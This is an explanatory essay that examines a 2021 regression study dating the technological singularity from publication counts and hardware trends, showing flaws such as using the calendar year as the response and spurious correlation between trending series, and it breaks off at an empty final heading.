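# Hardware Trends and Publication Counts as Predictors of AI Progress and the Singularity

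## The series, the milestones and the statistical tools

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start from things that are easy to count, such as the papers published each year, the computer memory a dollar buys, and the transistors on a chip. Several of these series have grown at a fairly steady rate for decades. Forecasters have extended them to date events that nobody can measure directly, such as the arrival of machines as intelligent as people, or a "technological singularity", a hypothesised point after which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and drives change too fast to foresee. For instance, *Analyzing Some Elements of Technological Singularity Using Regression Methods* (Priyadarshini, Mohanty and Cotton, 2021) fits equations to publication counts, memory prices, transistor counts and processor speeds, and then solves them for the years in which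 earlier authors expected the singularity.

A series used in this way is an indicator. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe indicators as variables with enough data to extrapolate a trend that has implications for the thing forecast. Here, a milestone is the dated event being forecast, such as human-level AI or a stated score on a test. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that a target usually needs to be well specified, so that people can later agree whether it came about. A test score easily meets that standard, but the singularity does not, because the people who have put dates on it had different events in mind.

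### Three authors, three events

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

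Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) brought the word "singularity" into wide use. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, meant the creation of any entity with greater-than-human intelligence. He listed four routes to it, which were intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain, which would not involve AI. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also repeated a remark by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

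The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he recounts predicting in 1999 that by 2029 an AI would pass a Turing test, which requires a machine to converse by text so well that people cannot tell it from a human. He equates a valid pass with human-level AI because he thinks it would show mastery of human language and common sense. He expects the singularity to happen when people merge with AI by connecting their brains to it. He derived his dates from projected amounts of computing power. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, notes in its summary of his 2005 book that he expressly ruled out the early 2030s for the singularity because human intelligence would not yet have expanded enough. He is imprecise about how much expansion is enough. In 2024 he wrote of extending our minds "many millions-fold"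 by 2045, while *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting a multiplication by a billion.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe the singularity as a chain of events that leads, over time, from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, whereas Good's comparison was with any one person. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three senses of the word: a loose sense, meaning ever faster change with unpredictable results; a core sense, meaning Good's intelligence explosion; and a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Sandberg, lists nine meanings. One is the point on an S-shaped growth curve where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most readers would expect.

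The date a forecast gives depends on which milestone it is for. Priyadarshini and colleagues define the singularity both as the point where machine intelligence equals or surpasses that of humans and as the point where technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. They present 2005–2030, from Vinge, and 2045, from Kurzweil, as rival dates. But Kurzweil's date for machines equalling humans is 2029, which falls inside Vinge's window, so much of their apparent disagreement comes from the definitions.

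Nobody has yet observed a singularity in Chalmers's core sense. Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and Kurzweil's dates still lie ahead. Forecasters therefore have no past case they can use to fit or test an equation. The Turing test is also loosely defined, because Alan Turing did not specify how to administer it. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil calls much harder than other versions. Eight years before Kurzweil's date for the test, Priyadarshini and colleagues already listed passing Turing tests among AI's achievements.

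### Four indicators and Moore's law

The 2021 study uses five series, which cover four kinds of indicator. Two of the series are publication counts, one for AI and one for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

| Indicator | Unit | Why it might bear on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Publication count | Papers per year in a database | Papers report new research, and research produces better methods |
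| DRAM price | Bits per dollar | Cheap memory lets programs hold more data and larger models |
| Transistors per chip | Number of transistors | A chip with more transistors can do more work |
| Processor speed | Million instructions per second (MIPS) | A faster processor gets through more calculation in the same time |

DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is a computer's working memory. The study gives its "price" in bits per dollar, so the figure rises as memory gets cheaper. Priyadarshini and colleagues read that rise as a sign that memory has become faster, which does not follow because bits per dollar measures cost, not speed. MIPS measures instructions per second without regard to cost, and a transistor count measures neither speed nor cost. The three hardware series have nonetheless tended to rise together.

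Moore's law concerns the third row of the table. The study at one point describes it as a doubling of computer speed every two years, which is a common mistake. Gordon Moore's original claim, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about the number of components (transistors, resistors and so on) on a chip, specifically the number that minimizes the cost per component. Putting more components on the same piece of silicon at first lowers the cost of each one, but past some point so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 in 1965, expected about 1,000 by 1970, and projected 65,000 by 1975, a doubling roughly every year. In 1975 he lowered his projected rate to a doubling every two years. The 1965 article also notes that smaller structures can run faster for the same power per unit of area, but that observation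 is separate from the claim about component counts.

Moore's law is not a law of nature. The Computer History Museum's short online history, *1965*, calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy because chip makers treated the predicted rate as a target. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the American semiconductor industry's trade association adopted it for an official roadmap.

### What a forecast has to establish

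To use an indicator to predict the date of a milestone, a forecaster must determine whether the series will continue, whether it tracks what AI can do, and whether a given level of it corresponds to the milestone.

Chess shows how well extrapolating a trend can work under favourable conditions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the trend. They correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, then the strongest human player, in 1997. Chess ratings are calculated from the results of games, so they measure playing skill directly. Kasparov's rating set the target on the same scale, which left only one real uncertainty, whether the trend would continue.

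For transistors or memory prices, all three questions remain open. Vinge allowed that hardware might level off in the early 2000s if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, in which case there might be no singularity. Chalmers doubted the link between hardware and AI, arguing in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck and so "hardware extrapolation is not a good guide". He wrote before large language models existed, but the gap he identified in reasoning from hardware to AI is real, because a faster computer running the same program gives the same answers sooner.

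The level of computing power that matters is perhaps the hardest thing to settle. Vinge reports a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought that the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand) of the power of the human brain. Others thought the gap might be as much as ten orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every two years, those two views differ by about 46 years. An alternative would be to measure progress toward human-level AI directly, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no metric for that existed.

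### Logarithms, fitted lines and errors

Series that grow by a constant percentage curve upward, which makes them hard to compare or extend by eye. Taking logarithms turns each curve into a straight line. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number, so it is 3 for 8 and 10 for 1,024. A series that doubles every year therefore rises by exactly 1 on this scale each year.

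The doubling time is the length of a period divided by the number of doublings in it. Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005. That is about 13.5 doublings, the base-2 logarithm of 11,200. His chart ends in 2023, so the doublings took place over eighteen years, or one every 16 months, which agrees with the rate he states elsewhere in the book.

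Real data scatter around any trend, and regression is the usual way to deal with this. It fits an equation that gives one variable, the response, from one or more others, the predictors. Take an invented series of components per chip over five years, with the year as predictor and the logarithm of the count as response:

| Year | Components | Base-2 logarithm | Fitted line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
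| 0 | 64 | 6 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 128 | 7 | 7.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 512 | 9 | 8.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 512 | 9 | 9.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 10 | 10.2 | −0.2 |

The fitted line is

logarithm = 6.2 + 1.0 × year.

Of all straight lines, this one gives the smallest sum of squared errors for the five points. Its slope of 1.0 means one doubling per year. Each error, or residual, is the observed value minus the value on the line. An error on the logarithmic scale corresponds to a ratio on the ordinary scale, so the error of +0.8 in year 2 means that the observed count of 512 was about 1.7 times the line's value of 294.

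R-squared measures how well the line fits the data. The squared errors in the table add up to 0.80. Guessing the average logarithm, 8.2, for every year would give squared errors that add up to 10.8. R-squared is 1 − 0.80/10.8, or about 0.93, so the line accounts for 93 percent of the variation in the data. Because the line was fitted to these same data, a high R-squared is not evidence that the line would predict a new observation equally well.

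Cross-validation means fitting the line to part of the data and measuring its error on the rest. Leaving out each of the five years in turn gives squared errors that add up to 1.66, about twice the 0.80 above. Statisticians call this sum the predicted residual error sum of squares (PRESS).

### Predicting beyond the data

Interpolation estimates a value between the first and last observations, and extrapolation estimates one outside them. Removing the last observation from the same invented series changes the best line only slightly, to 6.1 + 1.1 × year. For year 2, in the middle of the data, the original line gives 294 components and the new one gives 315. For year 14, the original line gives 1.2 million and the new one gives 3.0 million, because the small difference in slope has a larger effect further from the data.

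Extrapolation also assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue to produce it, which cannot be tested with the data. Forecasts of the singularity rely on this assumption both for years beyond the last one on record and for levels of machine intelligence beyond any that anyone has measured.

Moore's projection was itself an extrapolation. According to the Computer History Museum, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it eleven years. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, reported that the industry had reached his figure, especially in memory chips. The same line, extended another twenty years, would have given about 68 billion components per chip in 1995, but an Intel Pentium processor of that year held nearly 5 million transistors. Processors are somewhat less densely packed than memory chips, but that explains only a small part of this more than ten-thousandfold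 gap. Most of it comes from the change in slope, which Moore made only after seeing another decade of data.

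## A 2021 study that regressed the calendar year on five indicators

Priyadarshini and colleagues fitted three short equations that calculate a year from the level of an indicator, whereas Moore's 1965 projection calculated a number of components from the year. They wrote that most earlier research had treated the singularity as a concept or hypothesis, without experiments or numbers. They hoped that regression would identify the factors that lead to it and, if needed, help people prevent undesirable outcomes.

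### The data

The counts of AI and machine-learning papers came from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and ran to 31 March 2020. The DRAM prices came from a website devoted to Kurzweil's ideas about the singularity. The transistor counts and processor speeds came from a page on technological progress from Our World in Data, a research and data website linked to the University of Oxford.

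The study's stated reasons for using these three hardware series are that the data were recent and had enough points. The DRAM chart comes from a book published in 2005, and its data probably count as recent because part of the series is a projection. Semiconductor Technology from A to Z's *Capacity of dynamic RAM (bit) per euro*, a page from a website on chip manufacturing, shows a DRAM series and lists Kurzweil's website among its sources. The values for 1971–2000 came from the market-research firm VLSI Research. Those for 2001 and 2002 came from the 2002 update of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), in which the chip industry set out its expectations for future products, and those for 2003–2018 came from the 2004 update.

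A document from 2004 cannot contain recorded prices for 2005 to 2018. An earlier edition, ITRS (2000), lists separate cost tables for "near term" and "long term" years in its contents, so the roadmap's cost figures were intended as forecasts. If Priyadarshini and colleagues downloaded the same series, 14 of its 48 years are chip industry forecasts that the regression treats as observations.

In another chart from the same book, Kurzweil used the roadmap to project processor clock speeds for 2001–2016, according to *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. Actual speeds fell well short.

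Memory prices also began to fall more slowly. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price fell about tenfold every five years between 1957 and 2020, but from 2010 the rate slowed to roughly tenfold every 14 years. Bits per dollar therefore grew less than fourfold between 2010 and 2018, rather than the 40-fold or so expected from the long-run rate. Given the weight of memory in the study's first equation, this difference shifts the estimated year by about 2.3 years, a noticeable error but a small one compared with the problems described below.

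Anyone repeating the regression could avoid the forecasts by using Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a downloadable data set that goes back to 1957. But it records the cheapest retail listing, while Kurzweil's series gives cost at the time of production, so the two would not match exactly even for the same year.

The transistor data raise fewer doubts. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2026) draws on a collection maintained by Karl Rupp, a computational scientist. Where he gives several transistor counts per chip for one year, it uses the highest, so the series follows the leading chips rather than typical ones. The current version dates from 2023, so the study, submitted in November 2020, must have used an earlier one.

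### From the data to three equations

For the first equation, each row of data covers one year and contains the number of AI papers, the number of machine-learning papers, and the number of bits of DRAM that a dollar bought. Each row for the other two equations has only one indicator because, according to the study, there were too few data points to combine transistors and processor speed in one regression.

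The study first checked whether each indicator had a linear relationship with the year, and transformed the data where it did not. The equations use natural logarithms (ln), which differ from the base-2 logarithms of the previous section only in scale. A doubling adds 0.693 and a tenfold increase adds 2.303.

The study also used a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces the response with a power of itself. The analyst tries a range of exponents, here from −10 to 10, and keeps the one that brings the data closest to a straight line with normally distributed (bell-curve) errors. The study used an exponent of 1.1 for both transistors and processor speed. This bends the line only slightly, since an exponent of 1 would leave the response unchanged.

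The study then tested whether the errors followed a bell curve and whether their spread was constant. Its procedure also allowed for removing observations with an unusually large influence on the line and checking whether the model improved. Removing an observation can be legitimate when its value is a mistake, but such removals also tend to make the fit look better than it is, because the observations removed are often those that disagree most with the line.

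The first equation needed one more step because its three predictors rise together, a problem called multicollinearity. If AI papers, machine-learning papers and bits per dollar had all doubled in exactly the same years, any one of them would predict the year as well as all three, and it would be impossible to tell from the data how much weight to give each. Real series do not move together so exactly, but when they come close, small changes in the data can produce large changes in the weights.

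Analysts use the variance inflation factor to measure overlap among predictors. For each predictor, they fit a regression that predicts it from the others, then calculate 1/(1 − R-squared). In the 2021 study, a factor above 10 counted as a warning. A factor that high means the other predictors account for more than 90 percent of the variation in the one being checked.

To address this, the study used ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty equal to a constant K times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty pulls the coefficients toward zero and makes them more stable, but introduces some bias. The study set K at 0.11. Its plot of cross-validated error against the penalty shows changes only in the third decimal place, so K hardly affected the equation's accuracy. The penalty has more effect on how the equation divides the weight among papers and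 memory, and therefore on any claim about which of them is more important.

The three equations are:

Y = 1965.5085 + 1.5461 ln(AI) + 1.8306 ln(ML) + 0.9860 ln(RAM)

Y^1.1 = −31.8185 + 4.28581 ln(transistors)

Y^1.1 = 12.1780 − 3.9230 ln(MIPS)

AI and ML are the two publication counts, and RAM is bits per dollar.

### Y is the calendar year

In the regressions by Priyadarshini and colleagues, Y is the calendar year of each row in the data. They describe it as the "actual/true prediction" when they introduce the general form of a regression, but that doesn't explain what Y measures. The meaning is clear from their first equation, which has a constant of 1965.5 and which they solve by setting Y to 2005, 2030 and 2045.

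Nothing in those rows measures machine intelligence or records a singularity. The equation estimates the year in which a given combination of papers and memory prices occurred. That could be useful to someone who found an old table of these figures with the date torn off. Take round numbers for illustration: 10,000 AI papers, 10,000 machine-learning papers and a billion bits per dollar. The equation gives

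1965.51 + 14.24 + 16.86 + 20.43 = 2017.04,

so the table would probably date from about 2017. If all three figures were ten times as large, the estimate would rise by

(1.5461 + 1.8306 + 0.9860) × 2.303 = 10.05 years,

to 2027. In other words, the equation has learned that it takes about ten years for these indicators to grow tenfold together.

The study introduces the singularity only after fitting the regression. It sets Y to Vinge's 2005–2030 and Kurzweil's 2045, then looks for indicator levels that satisfy the equation. It could have used 1990 or 2500 instead. Because the dates are inputs, the regression cannot confirm either prediction or show which is more accurate.

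Nor does inserting a date produce a definite level for each indicator. One equation with three unknowns has infinitely many solutions, which the authors plot as a region in three-dimensional space. Starting from the round numbers above, these are three of the combinations that give 2045:

| What grows | AI papers | ML papers | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, by the same factor | 6.1 million | 6.1 million | 610 billion |
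| Only the papers | 39 million | 39 million | 1 billion |
| Only memory per dollar | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 × 10^21 |

In the first row, research and memory both keep growing, while in the last, research stands still and memory per dollar improves two-trillion-fold. The equation assigns both scenarios the same year, though it is hard to see why they should be equally close to superhuman AI.

All three coefficients are positive, so larger indicators go with later years. If Y were the date of the singularity, ten times as many papers on AI and machine learning would postpone it by 7.8 years, and cheaper memory would postpone it further. The paper concludes the opposite, that research and DRAM prices "can contribute immensely to Technological Singularity". The coefficients are positive simply because there were more papers and cheaper memory in later years.

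The authors misread the constant in the same way. When all three indicators equal 1, their logarithms are zero and Y equals the constant, 1965.5. The constant is therefore the equation's estimate of when the world produced one AI paper and one machine-learning paper a year and a dollar bought one bit of memory. That estimate may be poor, since it extrapolates backward beyond the data, but it has no bearing on when a singularity could happen. The authors take it to mean that their model guarantees a singularity after 1965–1966, and they list this as a limitation because it is "a very strong assumption to make".

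### The transistor equation reworked

For the second equation, the authors again insert the singularity dates. With 2045 the calculation goes as follows:

2045^1.1 = 4,382.9

ln(transistors) = (4,382.9 + 31.8)/4.28581 = 1,030.08

transistors = e^1,030.08 = 2.28 × 10^447

They report this as the minimum number of transistors for a singularity in 2045. For 2005–2030, they get a range from about 6.5 × 10^437 to 6.0 × 10^443, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. They did the calculation fifteen years after 2005, so they could have compared the lower figure with that year's chips, which had hundreds of millions of transistors.

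The coefficients are reasonable, though. What went wrong is almost certainly the number inserted for Y. Our World in Data (2024) gives 2,308 transistors for 1971. Putting that figure into the equation gives

Y^1.1 = −31.8185 + 4.28581 × 7.744 = 1.37,

and so Y = 1.33. As a calendar year, that would date one of the first microprocessors to the lifetime of the emperor Augustus. As a number of years since 1970, it gives 1971.3, which is right. The equation does equally well with later chips:

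| Transistors | Y from the equation | 1970 + Y | Actual year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,308 | 1.3 | 1971.3 | 1971 |
| 19.2 billion | 47.4 | 2017.4 | 2017 |
| 58.2 billion | 50.3 | 2020.3 | 2021 |

The middle row uses the count usually given for AMD's largest server processor of 2017. The last row uses another figure from Our World in Data, for a year that began after the authors submitted their paper. The equation's estimate of that year is off by less than a year.

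The paper does not mention counting years from 1970. That coding is inferred from the coefficients, and the recalculated values here do not appear in the paper. But it is hard to explain otherwise why the equation fits fifty years of chips so closely with this starting point and is off by hundreds of orders of magnitude without it. If this inference is right, inserting 2045 gives the number of transistors on a chip 2,045 years after 1970, in the year 4015. Growth at anything like the rate of Moore's law would lead to an absurd number by then.

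For the year 2045, the correct value of Y is 75:

75^1.1 = 115.5

ln(transistors) = (115.5 + 31.8)/4.28581 = 34.37

transistors = 8.5 × 10^14

The same method gives about 190 million transistors for 2005 and 2.4 trillion for 2030. These are ordinary extrapolations of Moore's law. Our World in Data calculates an average doubling time of 2.03 years between 1971 and 2021. At that rate, the 2021 figure would grow to about 2.1 × 10^14 transistors in 2045, a quarter of the equation's estimate. The gap comes mainly from the equation's exponent of 1.1, which shortens the doubling time from about 2.7 years in 1971 to about 1.8 years in 2017.

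With its starting point corrected, the transistor equation can be used to forecast transistor counts. To predict the singularity from those counts, a forecaster would still need evidence from outside the regression that superhuman intelligence requires a chip with 850 trillion transistors.

### Processor speed with the wrong sign

The third equation has a negative slope, −3.9230, so it assigns later years to slower processors. The study's result for 2045 is a speed of at most 1.378 × 10^−484 MIPS, which is too slow to finish a single instruction in the lifetime of the universe.

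This number is so small partly because, again, the equation uses the full calendar year. But recoding Y would not change the sign of the slope, which is negative even though computers have become faster. The most plausible explanation is that the study used a series that measures something other than speed. In a later copy of the Our World in Data page it cites, the only chart described in terms of MIPS shows computing efficiency in watts per MIPS, the electrical power a processor needs for a given speed. That quantity falls over time, which is consistent with the negative slope.

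The rate of change is loosely consistent with this explanation. If Y counts years since about 1970 here too, the quantity in the equation halves about every 1.8 years in the middle of the series. Our World in Data reports research showing that the energy needed for a fixed amount of computing halved every 1.5 years over six decades. The match is not close enough to confirm the explanation, and other falling series could have produced a similar slope. Either way, the equation cannot describe processor speed in MIPS, which the paper lists as the indicator analysed.

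The researchers write that the solutions to the third equation are too small compared with those of the other models, and they count this against the third model. They do not count the second equation's result of 10^447 transistors against the second model, although the two results are wrong by a similar number of orders of magnitude.

### Comparing the validation figures

Priyadarshini and colleagues validated the equations with PRESS, which leaves out one observation at a time, and with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the observations at random into five groups and predicts each group from an equation fitted to the other four. Both methods mostly test predictions for years within the range of the data, so neither tests extrapolation to 2045.

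| | Papers and memory | Transistors | Processor speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Y | Y^1.1 | Y^1.1 |
| Observations | Not stated | 23 | 23 |
| PRESS | 46.42 | 46.79 | 634.9 |
| Typical five-fold error | 3.83 | 1.41 | 5.55 |
| R-squared | 92.47% | 99.6% | 92.5% |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. The R-squared values for transistors and processor speed are calculated from the paper's reported slopes and standard errors.

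The study ranks the first equation as the best because it has the lowest PRESS. That figure is less than one percent below the transistor equation's, but it is in squared years, while PRESS for the other equations is in squared units of Y^1.1. PRESS is also a sum, so it depends on the number of observations, and there is no reason to assume that the first equation had 23.

The five-fold errors rank the first two equations in the opposite order. Comparing the size of the errors requires a common unit. In the middle of the transistor series, about 25 years after 1970, one unit of Y^1.1 is roughly two-thirds of a year, so the transistor equation's error of 1.41 is about 0.9 years. The first equation's error is 3.83 years, about four times as large. The transistor equation also has a much higher R-squared. On these figures, the number of transistors on a leading chip is a much better guide to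 the year than publication counts and memory prices combined.

The paper describes the 3.83 as a percentage error, which may be why it does not compare that figure directly with the other two. Elsewhere it expands the same abbreviation as "mean squared error of prediction", which must be the correct reading, because an error of 3.83 percent in a date around 2000 would be 77 years, longer than microprocessors have existed.

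The two validation methods should give similar results for the same equation, and for two of the three equations they do. Dividing the transistor equation's PRESS by 23 and taking the square root gives 1.43, close to the five-fold error of 1.41. For processor speed, the same calculation gives 5.25, against 5.55. But the first equation has a five-fold mean squared error of 14.68 and a PRESS of 46.42. At that error rate, only about three observations would produce a PRESS of 46.42, and forty would produce nearly 600. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or on a different scale.

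R-squared gives a hint about which, because it depends partly on how many years the data cover. If the rows are consecutive years, an R-squared of 92.47 percent and a mean squared error of 14.68 are consistent with roughly 45 to 48 years of data. The DRAM series that runs from 1971 to 2018 covers 48 years. A PRESS of 46.42 would instead be consistent with a series of fewer than twenty years.

Either possibility is a problem, because the longer series would have to include the roadmap's projected prices and the shorter one would break the study's rule of thumb. Under that rule, the number of observations should be more than ten times the number of parameters (the coefficients plus the constant). The first equation has four parameters, so it needs more than 40 observations. The other two have two parameters each, so their 23 observations are just enough.

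The study justifies the rule on the grounds that errors depend on one another in smaller samples. But sample size does not determine whether errors are dependent. In a yearly series, a disturbance such as a shortage of memory chips can affect several neighbouring years, and collecting more years of data does not remove that dependence.

The paper also reports a mean squared error of 1,451.15 for the first equation, which cannot be reconciled with its other figures. That value corresponds to a typical error of 38 years, whereas guessing the middle year for every row of a 48-year series would produce a typical error of only 14 years. An equation with errors that large could not account for 92 percent of the variation in the same data. The paper first presents the high mean squared error as evidence that the model's parameters are relevant, and later as a sign of bias from ridge regression.

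One of the confidence intervals, the ranges meant to express how uncertain each coefficient is, also contains a minor error. The constant in the transistor equation is −31.8185, but the paper gives its interval as 29.528 to 34.108, omitting both minus signs. The interval for the slope, 4.156 to 4.415, is correct, and its narrow range is consistent with the high R-squared.

### The authors' conclusion and their reservations

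Priyadarshini and colleagues conclude that academic progress in AI and machine learning, together with DRAM prices, contributes significantly to the singularity. They call the equation with these factors the best indicator of it, followed by the equations for transistors and then processor speed. Besides PRESS, they base this ranking on the implausibly small solutions for processor speed and on its five-fold error, which is higher than those of the other two. These results support ranking processor speed last, but not ranking the equation with academic progress and DRAM prices above the one for transistors.

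Even a sound ranking would show only which indicator predicts the year most accurately. Tree rings are similar in that they accurately indicate a tree's age but don't cause it to age. Papers or cheap memory could contribute to a singularity only by making AI more capable, and the study has no data on what AI systems could do in any year. Research and memory may well help, but the regression would give the same results if they did not.

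The paper acknowledges that ridge regression biased the coefficients of its first equation, so the usual confidence intervals and significance tests do not apply. It also says of this equation that "the prediction would not be accurate" and that computing values of Y from the biased coefficients would not be viable. This reservation is more serious than any in the paper's formal list of limitations, and it applies to the model the paper ranks first. The paper still cites the model's R-squared and its low value of the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, as signs that the model predicts well.

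In their list of limitations, they say that predictions should come with confidence intervals and that a simpler model might do as well as the first equation. They also list the speed and memory use of R, their statistical software, which could hardly matter for a data set of a few dozen rows. They do not list the choice of response, the missing starting year in the transistor equation or the possibility that some DRAM prices were forecasts.

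The study suggests that future work try other AI methods on the same question and add the processing power of quantum computers as a factor. A more flexible method or another predictor might date the rows more accurately, but the predicted variable would still be the calendar year.

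## Why unrelated trends correlate

Two unrelated series that both rise over time can have an R-squared as high as the 92.47 percent that Priyadarshini and colleagues report for papers and memory prices. Econometricians call such a result a spurious regression.

Two invented indicators, A and B, each have 23 yearly values. The natural logarithm of A rises by 0.30 a year and that of B by 0.20, so A grows about 35 percent a year and B about 22 percent. Each year, a random disturbance with a standard deviation (typical size) of 0.3 moves each logarithm above or below its trend line. The disturbances are independent between A and B and from one year to the next.

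The expected R-squared follows from the variances, where variance is the mean squared distance from the average. The numbers 1 to 23 have a variance of (23² − 1)/12 = 44. The trend therefore contributes 0.30² × 44 = 3.96 to the variance of log A, and the disturbances contribute 0.3² = 0.09:

share of A due to the trend = 3.96/4.05 = 0.978

share of B due to the trend = 1.76/1.85 = 0.951

expected R-squared between A and B = 0.978 × 0.951 = 0.93

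Neither series affects the other. Longer records make the problem worse, and the same calculation over 46 years gives 0.98. When the response variable is the calendar year, as in the 2021 study, A alone reaches 0.978, which measures only how closely log A follows a straight line over time.

The yearly changes in A and B, however, have an expected correlation of zero. The change in log A is 0.30 plus this year's disturbance minus last year's. A constant has no effect on a correlation, and the disturbances are independent.

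### Yule's marriages and deaths

The share of English marriages held in the Church of England fell between 1866 and 1911, and so did the death rate. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the two. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and with one predictor the square of the correlation is R-squared.) By the usual test, the odds against getting a correlation that high by chance were many millions to one.

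Yule thought the correlation was a fluke that would vanish over a much longer period, and that the test badly underestimated how likely such flukes were. He imagined an enthusiast attributing both declines to the spread of scientific thinking, and dismissed the idea as nonsense. He also disliked the common explanation that both series depended on time, because he did not regard time as a cause.

The test assumes that each observation is unaffected by the one before. A death rate that declines for decades violates that assumption, so 46 years of data contain far fewer than 46 independent pieces of evidence. Yule illustrated this with two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a whole cycle, their correlation is zero. But if the cycle lasts centuries and the record covers only a few decades, each wave looks nearly straight, and the correlation is almost always close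 to +1 or −1.

He then experimented by hand, drawing numbers from a bag and adding each to a running total to make a series of ten values. He did this for 600 pairs of series. The correlations averaged about zero, as expected for unrelated series, but had a standard deviation of 0.51, compared with 0.32 when he correlated random numbers without adding them up. He also tried smoother series in which a rise tended to follow a rise. More than a third of those correlations were above +0.9 or below −0.9.

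### Random walks

Yule's running totals are what statisticians now call random walks:

next value = present value + random shock

A shock to a series with a fixed trend, like A, is gone the following year, while a shock to a random walk stays in the total. With shocks of 0.3, a random walk will typically be about 0.3 × √22 = 1.4 away from its starting value after 22 years, while log A will still be about 0.3 from its trend line. A random walk can also have drift, a constant amount added every year, which makes it look much like a fixed trend with noise. Hardware series could plausibly be random walks with drift, since engineers start each design from the last one and rarely lose an improvement.

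In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated random walks to measure how often unrelated ones appear related. In each run they generated a response and between one and five predictors, all independent random walks with 50 values. They then applied the standard test of whether the predictors explain anything, set so that it should give a false alarm 5% of the time. They did 100 runs for each number of predictors, then repeated the exercise using the changes from one value to the next instead of the values themselves.

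| Predictors | False alarms, original values | Average R-squared, original values | False alarms, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

Adding irrelevant predictors raises the R-squared values, even though these values are corrected for the number of predictors. A study that tries several indicators at once is therefore more likely to report a misleadingly good fit than a study that tries only one.

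With one predictor, the usual test divides the estimated slope by its standard error, a measure of the slope's uncertainty. Analysts normally treat a result above about 2 or below about -2 as significant. Granger and Newbold calculated that for random walks of this length the threshold should be about 11.

Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017) were the first to derive the spread of Yule's correlations mathematically, in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* They used the continuous version of a random walk, which amounts to having infinitely many observations, and found a standard deviation of 0.49 (variance 0.2405). Yule's experiment with ten values per series had given 0.51, so going from ten observations to infinitely many barely changes the spread. In a simulation with 10,000 values per series, 95 percent of the correlations lay between −0.83 and +0.83, so an R-squared of 0.6 between two random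 walks is unremarkable.

Because the correlations do not shrink, more data makes the significance test worse. For a correlation r and n observations, the test ratio is

r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

An ordinary chance correlation of 0.49 gives a t-ratio of 3.9 with 50 observations and 56 with 10,000. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that in regressions between independent random walks, the t-ratio grows without limit as the sample grows, so an analyst who collects more years of data will become more confident in a relationship that doesn't exist.

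Using another measure of association instead of ordinary correlation does not help. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) finds the same fault in rank correlations, and *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) finds it in distance correlation, which can also detect curved relationships.

Series that drift but eventually return to an average are less troublesome, though not safe. Douissi, Ernst and Viens (2025), in *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths*, show that for one standard type the correlation settles on its true value given enough time. But Granger, Hyung and Jeon, in *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, found too many false positives for such series at every sample size, because the usual standard errors do not account for the dependence between neighbouring values. In short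 records the correlation itself can also be large. In an example from Granger and Newbold, two independent series of 20 values, in which each value keeps 90 percent of the previous one, have an expected R-squared of 0.47.

In 1980, the econometrician David Hendry showed that cumulative rainfall explained British inflation better than the money stock did (Hendry 2008, *Cointegration Analysis*). Cumulative rainfall is a running total, so it can only go up. Hendry produced this spurious regression to show that economists understood the problem well enough to create it at will.

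### A warning sign and its blind spot

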